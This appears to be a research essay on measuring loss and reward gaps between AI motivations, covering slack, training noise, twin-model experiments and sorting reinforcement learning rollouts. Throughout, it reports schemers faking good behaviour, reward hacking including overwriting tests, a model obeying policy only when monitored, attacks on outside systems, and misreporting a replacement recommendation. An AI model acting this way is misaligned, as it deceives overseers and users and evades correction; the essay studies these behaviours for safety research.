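# Measuring the loss gap between AI motivations in real training runs

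## What a loss gap is and why its size matters

A loss gap is the difference in average training loss between two AI models with different motivations, meaning what their choices aim at. Loss is a measure of error that training reduces, so the size of the gap can affect which of the two models training is likely to produce. Researchers who try to predict the motivations of advanced AI systems often cite loss gaps, but they have mostly had to guess the size of these gaps.

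*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as a means to gaining power later. According to one argument, training should remove schemers because they score slightly worse than models motivated by the task itself. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well on the task at hand, and it has to keep checking whether the moment to seize power has come. A model motivated by the task itself does neither, so it can put that effort into the task.

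Carlsmith tried to estimate how much worse a schemer would perform because of its extra reasoning. He imagined a network of 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps of computation on each input, and supposed that deciding to play along with training takes at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of the computation available for the task. There is also an argument that schemers have an advantage, because so many goals would lead a model to scheme that training can pick a simple one, which saves parameters. He put that saving at no more than 0.0001% of the parameters, and judged that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs it.

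He cautioned, however, that differences this small could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as how early the developers stop training or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning. The 0.1% is also a share of computation, not of loss, and the estimate doesn't convert one into the other. A model with spare capacity might do the extra reasoning without increasing its loss.

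### Loss, reward and the steps of training

A language model starts as a network with random parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

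Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a repeated cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the system runs a batch of examples through the model and combines their losses. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A gradient step then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

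*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small run in which researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. Each batch held 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the run took 95,368 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, every 5,000 to 10,000 steps.

In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, each reinforcement learning step used 48 prompts with 16 responses each, or 768 rollouts. That stage ran for 2,604 steps with a checkpoint every 200, which left about 13 copies of the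 model to examine. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for any signal that drives the updates, so his remarks about it also cover loss.

The last term is the seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing only the seed can make a large difference. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs on deliberately corrupted text that differed only in their seed. In two of them the loss climbed and stayed high, while the other two remained stable. On clean text, this didn't happen with any of 20 seeds.

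### Slack

Carlsmith, in *On "slack" in training*, uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves to lower-scoring models. When slack is low, the fact that a model scores below what it could achieve is a strong reason to think training will not produce it. That fact counts for little when slack is high, and many more kinds of model remain possible. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits slip, and high slack to a firm whose staff can goof off for most of the day as long as they bring in some money now and then.

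He admits that he has no good way to make the idea much more precise and that thinking in these terms may turn out to be misleading. He also makes what he calls a naive guess that pre-training currently has less slack than reinforcement learning fine-tuning. Batch sizes are one reason to believe this, since a pre-training step can average over two million scored predictions and a reinforcement learning step over a few hundred scored attempts. But the guess could be wrong because gaps may also be larger in reinforcement learning, where one model can earn the full reward on a task and another nothing. Testing it would require measuring both quantities.

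Developers may also be able to control slack, for instance by training longer and on more data. Carlsmith leans towards wanting less of it, because less slack means more confidence about what sort of model training will produce. He finds it close to wishful thinking to hope, as some people do, that slack will let a model turn out well even when the training signal rewards some bad behaviour. His reason is that a model that departs from the highest-scoring behaviour need not depart from it in the direction anyone wants.

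In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith also suggests testing how different amounts of slack affect which goals models learn and how strongly training favours simple or fast ones, to the extent that slack can be defined precisely. He adds that this work would overlap with the general study of how models change during training, because "more training" is his paradigm case of less slack.

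### The gap and what to set it against

Write $\ell(M,x)$ for the loss of model $M$ on a training example $x$, and $D$ for the distribution from which the training examples come. The loss gap between models A and B is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(A,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(B,x)].$$

A positive loss gap means A does worse. The reward gap is the same difference calculated with average reward instead of loss, so a positive value means A does better. Either gap is informative about motivation only if A and B are otherwise alike, because a difference in skill will obscure the effect of motivation.

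No one can observe a network's motivations directly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours whichever actions the model believes will lead to some outcome. The paper offers this definition as a way to predict behaviour and makes no claim about the network's internal workings. Under this definition, the evidence for a motivation is how a model's choices change when its beliefs or situation change. Experiments usually measure a disposition, a narrower behavioural tendency that researchers can test and use as a proxy for the motivation.

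Informally, slack is large when the loss gap is small compared with the noise of training. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 five-minute training runs of very small language models on a desktop computer, which serve as a toy example. Repeats of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte (a unit of loss), and halving the model's depth setting improved the loss by 0.353, about nine times as much. A difference that large is hard to miss, but one of 0.001 would have been one thirty-eighth of the noise. The runs compared recipes rather than motivations, and the unchanged recipe completed only 20 gradient steps, so the ratio doesn't carry over to larger runs.

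"Noise" in such a comparison can mean any of three quantities, and the same gap can be tiny relative to one and large relative to another.

Evaluation error is the uncertainty about a fixed model's loss that comes from testing it on a finite sample. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the thing to compare it with is the measured gap, because it decides whether a researcher can see the gap at all. Testing both models on the same examples helps a great deal. If $a$ and $b$ are their losses on one example, then

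$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b),$$

and similar models find the same examples hard, so the last term cancels much of the variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the error into the luck of which questions are on the test and the luck of which answer the model happens to generate. On a coding test of 164 questions, he calculates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers brings that down to between 2 and 4.

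Loss gaps may call for far larger samples. Suppose the true gap is 0.0001 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take four million examples for the gap to reach two standard errors. That is a large test, but the small pre-training run described earlier used nearly 49 million sequences. A gap too small to detect in an evaluation may still influence training, because the amount of test data has no effect on the training run.

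Training itself produces gradient noise. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the usual definitions: $g_i$ is the gradient from one example, $G=\mathbb{E}[g_i]$ is the full gradient, and $\Sigma=\mathrm{Cov}(g_i)$ measures how much gradients vary between examples. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent examples leaves noise with covariance $\Sigma/B$, so larger batches give less noisy steps. The relevant comparison is between this noise and the part of $G$ that pushes the model from A towards B, rather than between the noise and the loss gap. The gap is a difference in loss, whereas the gradient is the slope of the loss, so the same gap can come with a large gradient over a short distance in parameter space or a small gradient over a long distance.

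Small pushes also add up. If the push pointed the same way at every step and the noise were independent between steps, then over $T$ steps the push would grow like $T$ and the noise like $\sqrt{T}$. Over 95,368 steps, the ratio of push to noise would grow about 309-fold. Real runs meet neither condition exactly, but a gap that is invisible in any single batch can still matter over a whole run.

Run-to-run spread is how much the outcome varies when someone repeats the whole recipe with new seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this spread was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that evaluations usually quote, with the test questions fixed and the model always choosing its most probable token. Until that check, the team had compared recipes as though the spread were zero. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues looked for a way to estimate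 the spread with less training. They trained 20 models of one billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks on which these models disagreed most were largely the ones on which a single run's score varied most between its last few checkpoints. One run can therefore give a rough idea of the spread in benchmark scores, but this doesn't show whether the same is true for dispositions.

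The spread in final loss across seeds is a natural comparison for a loss gap, but it doesn't show whether training was sensitive to the gap within each run. If the spread is 0.01 and the gap is 0.0001, a developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest loss is choosing almost entirely by the luck of the seed. Even so, every run might have moved from A to B, with each ending at a slightly different loss for unrelated reasons. To find out, one has to look at how the disposition varies across seeds.

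### When the gap is exactly zero

The gap is the product of two factors, $\Delta=p\,d$, where $p$ is the share of training examples on which A and B behave differently and $d$ is the average difference in loss on those examples. A schemer's extra reasoning would raise its loss very slightly on nearly every example. A model that refuses to cheat on a badly written test might lose the whole reward, but only on the rare task that offers the chance to cheat. These two cases could have the same $\Delta$.

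Carlsmith's gold-coin example is the case where $p$ is zero. Developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold things. One possible model is motivated by gold coins and another by anything gold. They act identically on every training input, so the gap between them is exactly zero, and bigger batches, longer runs or removing all noise would not change that. Intense pressure for reward would count against models that sometimes chase red things or waste time thinking before they go for the gold, but it would not favor either of these two over the other. Training data that placed a gold cupcake within easier reach than a gold coin, and rewarded only the coin, would separate them by making $p$ greater than zero.

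The same structure turns up with reward-seeking, a motivation that worries safety researchers more. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define a reward-seeker as a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This covers a model that values reward for its own sake and one that pursues it for some further end, such as a schemer that plays along under supervision. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the narrower classic type, which "wants high reward on the current episode". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out that whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that pursues its developers' intentions. Training then has nothing to penalise, but the difference in motivation still matters once training ends. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection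 model* makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

The speed argument against schemers is in effect that they are not in the gold-coin position, because their private reasoning makes their work slightly worse. If the reasoning doesn't make their work worse, the gap is zero and the argument fails. If it does, the size of the effect has to be measured, and even then researchers disagree about how much a lower loss determines what training produces.

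### Five ways to measure

Researchers can train two models that differ only in one deliberately instilled disposition and compare their losses on the same training data. Within a single reinforcement learning run, they can sort rollouts by whether the model reasoned about its reward and compare the average reward of the two groups. *Physics of RL* builds this split into a mathematical model. Researchers can also measure gradient noise and express it as a batch size, called the gradient noise scale. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) re-examined how useful this scale is as a guide to efficient batch sizes, using models of one and seven billion parameters. They can retrain one recipe with many seeds, as in *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Or they can test one disposition at successive checkpoints of a real run, as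 Højmark and colleagues did with reward-seeking during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3.

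## Training twin models that differ in one disposition

The most direct way to measure a loss gap is to build the two models that the arguments are about. A researcher copies one checkpoint of a real training run, instils a different disposition in each copy, and then continues the original training on both. These twin models start from the same parameters and see the same data, so a difference between their losses should come from what the researcher did to them. But instilling a disposition also damages a model in ways unrelated to motivation, and most of the effort goes into separating the two effects.

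### The procedure

To test, for example, whether a reward-seeker gets a lower loss than a model that just tries to do the task as intended, the researcher first chooses a checkpoint and saves everything needed to resume the run from there. This includes the position in the data, the learning rate (which sets the size of each gradient step) and the training software's running averages of past gradients. An early checkpoint leaves more training in which to observe the twins, but the model may still be too weak to take on the disposition. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tried to make models of several sizes either more or less prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that violate the intent of the task. One small model gave irrelevant or off-task answers 10 to 15% of the time, and it was the only one that didn't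 hack less after training on documents meant to discourage hacking.

The next step is to instil the dispositions. Hu and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented texts that describe it as having some trait. In one set of documents, Anthropic's model Claude never reward hacks, and in the other it reward hacks whenever it can. Neither set contained demonstrations, so the models had to learn the behaviour from descriptions. Other researchers use supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

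Behavioural tests then have to confirm that the twins differ, and only in the intended way. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, documents about a Claude that hacks raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents about a Claude that doesn't hack lowered it to 3.5%. But explicit reasoning about how to get reward increased in both copies, from 0.5% to 7.3% in one and to 2.2% in the other. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents against hacking said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. These twins would therefore not be suitable for comparing a reward-seeker with a model indifferent to reward.

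Højmark and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to each favour one of three authorities: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. When asked whom it optimised for, the user-favouring copy still named the grader on 5% of questions and the leadership on 7%. The grader-favouring copy named each of the other two authorities on at most 1% of questions, and the leadership-favouring copy did so on at most 2%. Earlier versions of the user-favouring copy also reasoned about which authority outranks which, although nothing in the training data taught them to. Extra, unintended reasoning like this may affect a twin's loss too.

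Scheming is the hardest disposition to confirm, because a capable schemer might behave well in the tests meant to identify it. Carlsmith suggests getting around this by studying the components of scheming separately, such as awareness of being in training or goals that reach beyond the current task. A twin experiment could measure one component's effect on the loss without producing a complete schemer.

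Once the twins pass these tests, the researcher resumes the original training on both, with the same batches in the same order and the same learning rates. At intervals, the researcher measures both twins' losses on the same held-out data, which is text from the training distribution that neither has trained on. If the run uses each text only once, the next batch can serve as held-out data, because the software already computes the loss on each batch before updating on it.

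### How much data the comparison needs

Let $d_i$ be the reward-seeking twin's loss on held-out token $i$ minus the task-focused twin's loss on the same token. The estimated gap and its standard error over $n$ independent tokens are

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Because both twins find the same tokens hard, $s_d$ can be much smaller than the standard deviation of either twin's loss.

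Some invented numbers show how much this saves. Suppose each twin's loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the true gap is 0.0001 nats. To get a standard error of half the gap, the researcher needs

$$n=\left(\frac{0.5}{0.00005}\right)^2=10^8,$$

or 100 million tokens. If the twins predicted different texts instead, the standard deviation of the difference would be $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx4.2$ nats, and each twin would need about 7.2 billion tokens.

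The one-billion-parameter run described earlier processed 100 million tokens in about 48 steps. But 100 million tokens is the bare minimum, because with a standard error of half the gap, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors, the researcher would need nearly 200 million tokens.

Tokens are not independent, however, and this raises the number further. If one twin has picked up slightly wrong ideas about AI companies, it will do a little worse on token after token of any article about them. An article of 4,096 tokens then carries much less information about the gap than 4,096 unrelated tokens would. When each sequence has $m$ tokens and the differences within it have an average correlation of $\rho$, the required number of tokens grows by a factor of

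$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

When $m$ is 4,096, even a correlation of 0.001 raises the number of tokens needed about fivefold, from 100 million to 510 million. A correlation of 0.01 would raise it to 4.2 billion.

The usual remedy is to treat each document, rather than each token, as one unit of the sample. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Natural Schemers*. They measured a deliberately altered model's loss on about a million tokens of web text and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling documents. A million tokens is enough to detect serious damage, but with the invented standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be at least 0.0005 nats, five times the gap in the example.

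In reinforcement learning, the twins generate their own answers. Even if the researcher gives both the same tasks, the random variation in their attempts doesn't cancel when their rewards are compared. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each twin has a 50% chance of success on every task. The researcher would then need 20,000 rollouts from each twin for a reward gap of 0.01 to reach two standard errors.

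These calculations all concern one pair of models. If the researcher instilled the same dispositions again with a new seed, the new twins would differ slightly from the first pair, so a convincing result needs several pairs.

### How instilling a disposition damages a model

A loss gap of 0.0001 nats is small compared with the changes fine-tuning can accidentally cause in a model. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that they can study it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 organisms that other researchers had released, all small language models with a hidden rule for answering yes-or-no questions. On a test of chat quality, the organisms' scores averaged 85.7% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues also had another model try to distinguish the organisms' written reasoning on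 maths problems from the original model's. The organisms scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means it can't tell them apart.

The amount of damage depends on the training recipe, even when the instilled behaviour is equally strong. Two other organisms showed the same planted quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. Wang and colleagues then trained medical models to show demographic biases, such as favouring one diagnosis when the patient is a woman. Among the models that learned their bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept more of their general medical accuracy than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The difference ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 across the three biases, on a scale where 1 means the model is as accurate as the original. If a researcher instilled reward-seeking with one recipe and task-focus with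 the other, such a difference would look like a loss gap between the motivations.

Part of the damage is that the twin learns false facts. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained their model organism on documents that replaced real facts about the model's deployment with fictional ones, and its accuracy on questions about its own situation dropped by nearly eight standard errors. A twin that believes false things will predict true text slightly worse, whatever its motivation. Further training on real text may correct the false beliefs, and may also remove the disposition if it depended on them.

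Researchers can reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues did so by averaging the altered parameters $W_T$ with the original ones $W_0$:

$$W=(1-q)W_0+qW_T.$$

In a model with an age bias, moving $q$ from 1 towards 0 raised medical accuracy from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original. The bias was just as strong at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, but fell below the study's threshold at 0.6 and lower. A little averaging could therefore reduce the damage to the twins, but would not eliminate it.

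### The control twin

The loss of a twin $X$ after $t$ further steps of training can be written as

$$L_X(t)=L_0(t)+m_X(t)+c_X(t),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the untouched run, which continues from the same checkpoint with nothing instilled. The cost of the motivation is $m_X$, and the cost of the procedure that instilled it is $c_X$. For twins A and B, the raw gap is

$$L_A-L_B=(m_A-m_B)+(c_A-c_B).$$

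Only the first bracket is the loss gap relevant to arguments about motivation. Giving both twins the same treatment makes the second bracket smaller, but the raw gap does not show how small it is.

A control twin helps to separate a disposition's effect on loss from the effect of the extra training used to instil it. The researcher gives a third copy the same amount and kind of extra training, but on a neutral trait, such as a belief about a fictional building regulation. The neutral trait should have almost no effect on loss, so the difference in loss between the control twin and the untouched run estimates the effect of the extra training itself.

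Suppose the untouched run has a loss of 2.0000 nats, the reward-seeking twin 2.0065 and the task-focused twin 2.0052 (these numbers are invented too). Without a control, reward-seeking would appear to raise the loss by 0.0065. Suppose also that three control twins with different neutral traits come out at 2.0049, 2.0050 and 2.0053. The procedure alone then raises the loss by about 0.0051, which leaves roughly 0.0014 attributable to reward-seeking and almost nothing to task-focus.

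Subtracting a control's loss from both twins still leaves a difference of 0.0013 between them. The controls show how large a difference the procedure can produce by itself. Here, neutral traits differ from one another by up to 0.0004, so the 0.0013 difference is probably not just an accident of the procedure. If the neutral traits had differed by 0.0020, the 0.0013 difference could easily have been an accident. This is a reason to train several control twins, since a single one doesn't show the range.

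The controls are useful only if their treatment matches, and in published experiments it often doesn't. Hu and colleagues roughly matched how often their two sets of documents mentioned reward hacking and machine learning, but one set had 149.9 million tokens and the other 92.3 million. They checked whether this mattered and found that most of the change in hacking came within about the first 59 million tokens. This suggests the difference in size had little effect on the behaviour, but damage could have kept building up after the behaviour stopped changing.

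Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained their model organism on about 22 million tokens of synthetic documents and 718 example tasks, but trained their control on only 100 of those tasks. They acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of the traits' content from the effect of the amount of training, and that a control trained on an equal volume of neutral data could do so.

Matching the volume of training documents may not be enough either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on Anthropic's Haiku model, one set of documents raised the rate of hacking by 3.1 percentage points and the other lowered it by 1.2. A disposition further from the model's existing character may require larger changes to its parameters, and so do more harm. It would be sensible to check that the control has learned its neutral trait as firmly as the twins learned theirs, and that its parameters have moved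 about as far.

### The gap over continued training

The researcher should report the gap as a curve, measured at many points after the original training resumes. A single measurement taken right after the disposition is instilled would mostly reflect damage from that process, and one taken much later might miss a real gap that has since closed. The researcher also has to repeat the behavioural tests along the way, because the curve is hard to interpret without them.

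Suppose the reward-seeking twin starts with a higher loss than the untouched run, and the two losses later converge. This could have at least three explanations, which imply different things about the motivation.

| Explanation | Loss compared with the control twins | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|
| The damage healed | About the same throughout | Disposition remains |
| The disposition vanished | Higher at first, then the same | Disposition fades |
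| The model learned to pursue it more cheaply | Higher at first, then the same | Disposition remains |

Twins are likely to recover unevenly from side effects. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model organism complied with 5.5% of forbidden requests on a safety test, compared with 0.3% for the original model. After a short stretch of reinforcement learning on a different task, this side effect was gone, but the organism's honesty under pressure, which had also declined, got worse. They tested only one of their reinforcement learning runs this way, but the result suggests that one good benchmark score doesn't mean a twin has recovered.

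It is also hard to be sure that a disposition has vanished. Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed the most harmful behaviour from models trained on documents about a hacking Claude. For example, the models' attempts to overwrite the tests that graded their code fell to about zero. In another experiment, similar models very rarely reasoned about reward after supervised training. Hu and colleagues then trained them on tasks that rewarded hacking, and the ones previously trained on those documents began to reason about reward much more often than the others. A disposition can evidently lie dormant, so a test may miss it because nothing has triggered it yet.

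The explanation that a motivation comes to need less computation during training matters most for the argument about schemers, which depends on their extra reasoning continuing to need a lot of it. Redwood Research points out that a model can cache most of the reasoning behind a goal, so that it acts as though it were working out how to get reward without doing so every time. If training reduces the computation a motivation needs in this way, measurements from the first few hundred steps are a poor guide to how much it needs over the whole run.

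Redwood Research also describes how the motivation itself could change. A schemer needs some computation that makes it pursue reward only because this serves its long-term goal. Training never uses the part that would make it stop pursuing reward, so that part might degrade and leave a model that simply seeks reward. The gap would close while behaviour in training stayed the same, and only a test that can distinguish a schemer from a reward-seeker would reveal the change.

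### What published experiments have measured

No published work found as of October 2026 directly measures the loss gap between two motivations on the original training data. The closest experiments instil dispositions in models and study how the models behave, and only a few report anything about loss or reward.

Hu and colleagues come closest to the twin design, because they trained copies of the same models in opposite directions. They noticed that models trained on synthetic documents got lower reward in later reinforcement learning than models that weren't, and also wrote fewer correct Python functions. They describe the work as preliminary, give no figures for the difference in reward, and don't compare the two opposite copies with each other. The result fits the idea that training on synthetic documents itself reduces performance, but it leaves open whether one disposition reduced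 performance more than the other.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to care about the total help it gives to all users and to treat rules as means to an end. They then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks where a company policy required it to serve users badly. At every stage they measured its loss on web text, which stands in for the original training data, and they concluded that capability was "essentially unchanged". This is useful evidence that careful training can avoid serious damage. But their sample of a million tokens is too small to rule out the tiny loss gaps that arguments about scheming rely on, and they compared the model with its own earlier stages instead of with a twin that has another motivation.

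Their data allow a rough estimate of a reward gap. In one task, the model sells software plans and earns a reward of 1 for selling the expensive plan and 0 for anything else. In another, it earns 1 for passing sensitive questions to a weaker model instead of answering them. A model's average reward is therefore close to the share of attempts in which it follows the policy, although the published shares for the sales task leave out conversations that ended without a purchase. Before reinforcement learning, the organism followed the policy in 9.9% of monitored sales conversations and the control in 47.3%. For the sensitive questions, the figures were 19.4% and 95.8%. The control's average reward was higher by about 0.37 in the sales task and 0.76 on the sensitive questions.

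These gaps are huge because the policy conflicted with the organism's goal on almost every attempt. A schemer that plays along with training would not face this conflict, so these results are not a good guide to the gap scheming would produce. The organism and the control were also trained unequally, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the goal.

Within eight steps of reinforcement learning on the sales task, the organism was following the policy in every monitored conversation and earning the maximum reward. It still mostly ignored the policy in conversations that appeared unmonitored. All of the training attempts were monitored, so following the policy only when watched earned as much as always following it. The reward gap closed because the organism had learned to act on its disposition without losing reward in training.

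Other teams have built models that would suit a twin experiment but have mainly studied their behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used their three gpt-oss-120b model organisms to check a test for reward-seeking that compares paired copies with opposite beliefs about the grader. They also examined two reward hackers that Redwood Research trained, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5. The paper reports which authority each model sides with, but not the models' loss or reward on the original training tasks.

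Wang and colleagues surveyed eleven earlier projects. All eleven reported how often the model showed the intended behaviour, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge. *Auditing Hidden Objectives* and *AuditBench*, which instilled hidden goals or quirks for investigators to find, reported only one of the survey's five properties, the intended behaviour. *Sleeper Agents*, which instilled deceptive behaviour that a trigger sets off, did include capability tests and found shifts of 1 to 6% in both directions. The five properties did not include loss on the original training data, perhaps because most of these projects were designed to test detection methods, which did not require measuring how a disposition affects that loss.

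### Implanted and naturally grown motivations

Even a perfect twin experiment would measure only the loss gap from an implanted motivation. The gap from a motivation that arose during training might be larger or smaller, and there are reasons to expect either.

An implanted motivation could raise the loss more than one that develops naturally, because it arrives after the network has already formed other habits. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model organism often wrote out long comparisons between the harm to one customer and the harm to all the future users it could no longer help if the company withdrew it. A motivation present for most of a run would have had much longer to become efficient. Also, if training does remove motivations that raise the loss, those that survive to the end of a natural run will tend to raise it only slightly, whereas a researcher can implant one that raises it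 a lot and measure it before training has had time to remove it.

But an implanted disposition may also be too shallow to show the full loss gap. A habit that responds to one kind of cue adds almost nothing to the average loss, whereas a real schemer might have to check for an opportunity on every example. The behaviour that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues instilled carried over to similar tasks and to new signals that someone was watching, but not to separate tests of whether the model would protect itself from replacement. In one of those tests, the model misreported a recommendation to replace it in 13% of attempts before reinforcement learning, and less often afterwards.

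Carlsmith ranks such experiments by realism, from behaviour that researchers induce artificially, through behaviour that appears in normal training, to behaviour that appears even in training designed to discourage it. Most twin experiments would sit at the artificial end. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by instilling only traits that ordinary training might produce, with no demonstrations of the final behaviour. They admit that they chose the traits so that the behaviour would follow from them. In the sales task, their method worked fully on one other model and partly on a second, but it failed on Nvidia's Nemotron models.

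In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) let a motivation develop through training instead of implanting it. They gave a model the size of Anthropic's Opus a large amount of reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in training and attacked outside computer systems in simulated tests when this would help its score. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader. The starting checkpoint never carried out such attacks. Their summary compares the two models' behaviour but does not give a difference in reward or loss. Such a difference would be hard to interpret anyway, because Hacker-Opus had also had much more practice.

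A better comparison would split one run into two copies. One would train on hackable environments, while the other, the control twin, would train for the same number of steps on the same environments with the loopholes closed. Both would then return to the original training. The reward-seeking in the first copy would have developed under pressure from reward. The control would still be imperfect, because closing the loopholes also changes which skills the model practises, and this would cause some of the difference in loss.

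This approach depends on being able to train a model that has the motivation in question. Redwood Research expects that if reward-seeking is common, it will be easy to create natural examples of it that are identifiably misaligned. It is less confident that anyone could do the same for schemers, whose loss gap researchers have argued about most.

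## Comparing rewards inside one reinforcement learning run

A twin experiment needs a second model, but one reinforcement learning run may already contain the comparison. The same model can think about how the grader will score it in one attempt and just work on the task in the next. A researcher can sort the attempts into these two groups and estimate the reward gap by comparing their average rewards.

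### Why the printed loss does not measure performance

Reinforcement learning software prints a loss at each step, as pre-training software does. But because of how the software scores answers, a model can improve greatly without this loss falling. The model card *pretraining priors d26 rl* describes a small run from August 2026 in which the model answered 16 questions per step, 16 times each. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers received 0. The software then calculated each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of all 16 answers to the same question.

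Suppose the model gets 4 of the 16 right. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If the model later gets 12 right, the advantages are 0.25 and −0.75. The 16 advantages always add up to zero.

One common form of the loss for a group of $G$ answers is

$$L=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}A_i,$$

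where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the model gave that answer when it wrote it, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability it gives it now. On freshly written answers the two probabilities are equal. The loss is then minus the average advantage, which is zero whether the model got 4 answers right or 12. The gradient of the loss is not zero, so the model can still learn from it.

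Other software uses the logarithm of the probability in place of the ratio. That loss usually isn't zero, but it depends on whether the better answers were the more probable ones rather than on how many were right. The average reward before the subtraction does track performance, so the quantity to measure in reinforcement learning is a reward gap.

### Sorting rollouts by their reasoning

To measure the gap, a researcher uses a classifier, usually another language model, to read the written reasoning in every rollout and flag those where the model being trained reasons about what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues give a clear example from a late checkpoint of o3. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included metadata showing that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader.

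For each prompt $x$, the researcher then computes

$$d_x=\bar R_{\text{flagged}}(x)-\bar R_{\text{unflagged}}(x)$$

and averages $d_x$ over all the prompts that have rollouts of both kinds. Many training methods already sample several rollouts per prompt. One of them is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which uses group averages like those in the example above. With such a method, the only extra expense is the classifier.

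Comparing rollouts on the same prompt is important because harder prompts may lead the model to think about the grader more often. Suppose that reasoning about the grader has no effect, and that the model succeeds in 90% of rollouts on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones. If it reasons about the grader in 10% of the easy rollouts and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each, the rollouts with this reasoning will succeed 40% of the time and the others 69%. Reasoning about the grader would seem to reduce the reward by 0.29, whereas comparing rollouts within each prompt gives the correct effect of zero.

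*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for a different trait, how often a rollout repeats its final answer after first reaching it. When Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, was trained with GRPO, successful rollouts repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones on the same prompt. No published work found as of October 2026 reports the equivalent figure for reasoning about the grader.

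The amount of data needed depends on how often the model reasons about the grader. Suppose every attempt has a 50% chance of success and the model reasons about the grader in 5 of the 16 attempts at each prompt. The researcher then needs about 730 prompts, or 46 steps at 16 prompts per step, for a gap of 0.02 to reach two standard errors. If the model reasons about the grader in only one attempt in 1,000, fewer than 2% of prompts will have any such attempt, and the researcher needs about 168,000 prompts. The gap is therefore hardest to measure early in the run, when reward-seeking is still rare and a developer would most like to know whether it will spread.

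### The "Physics of RL" model

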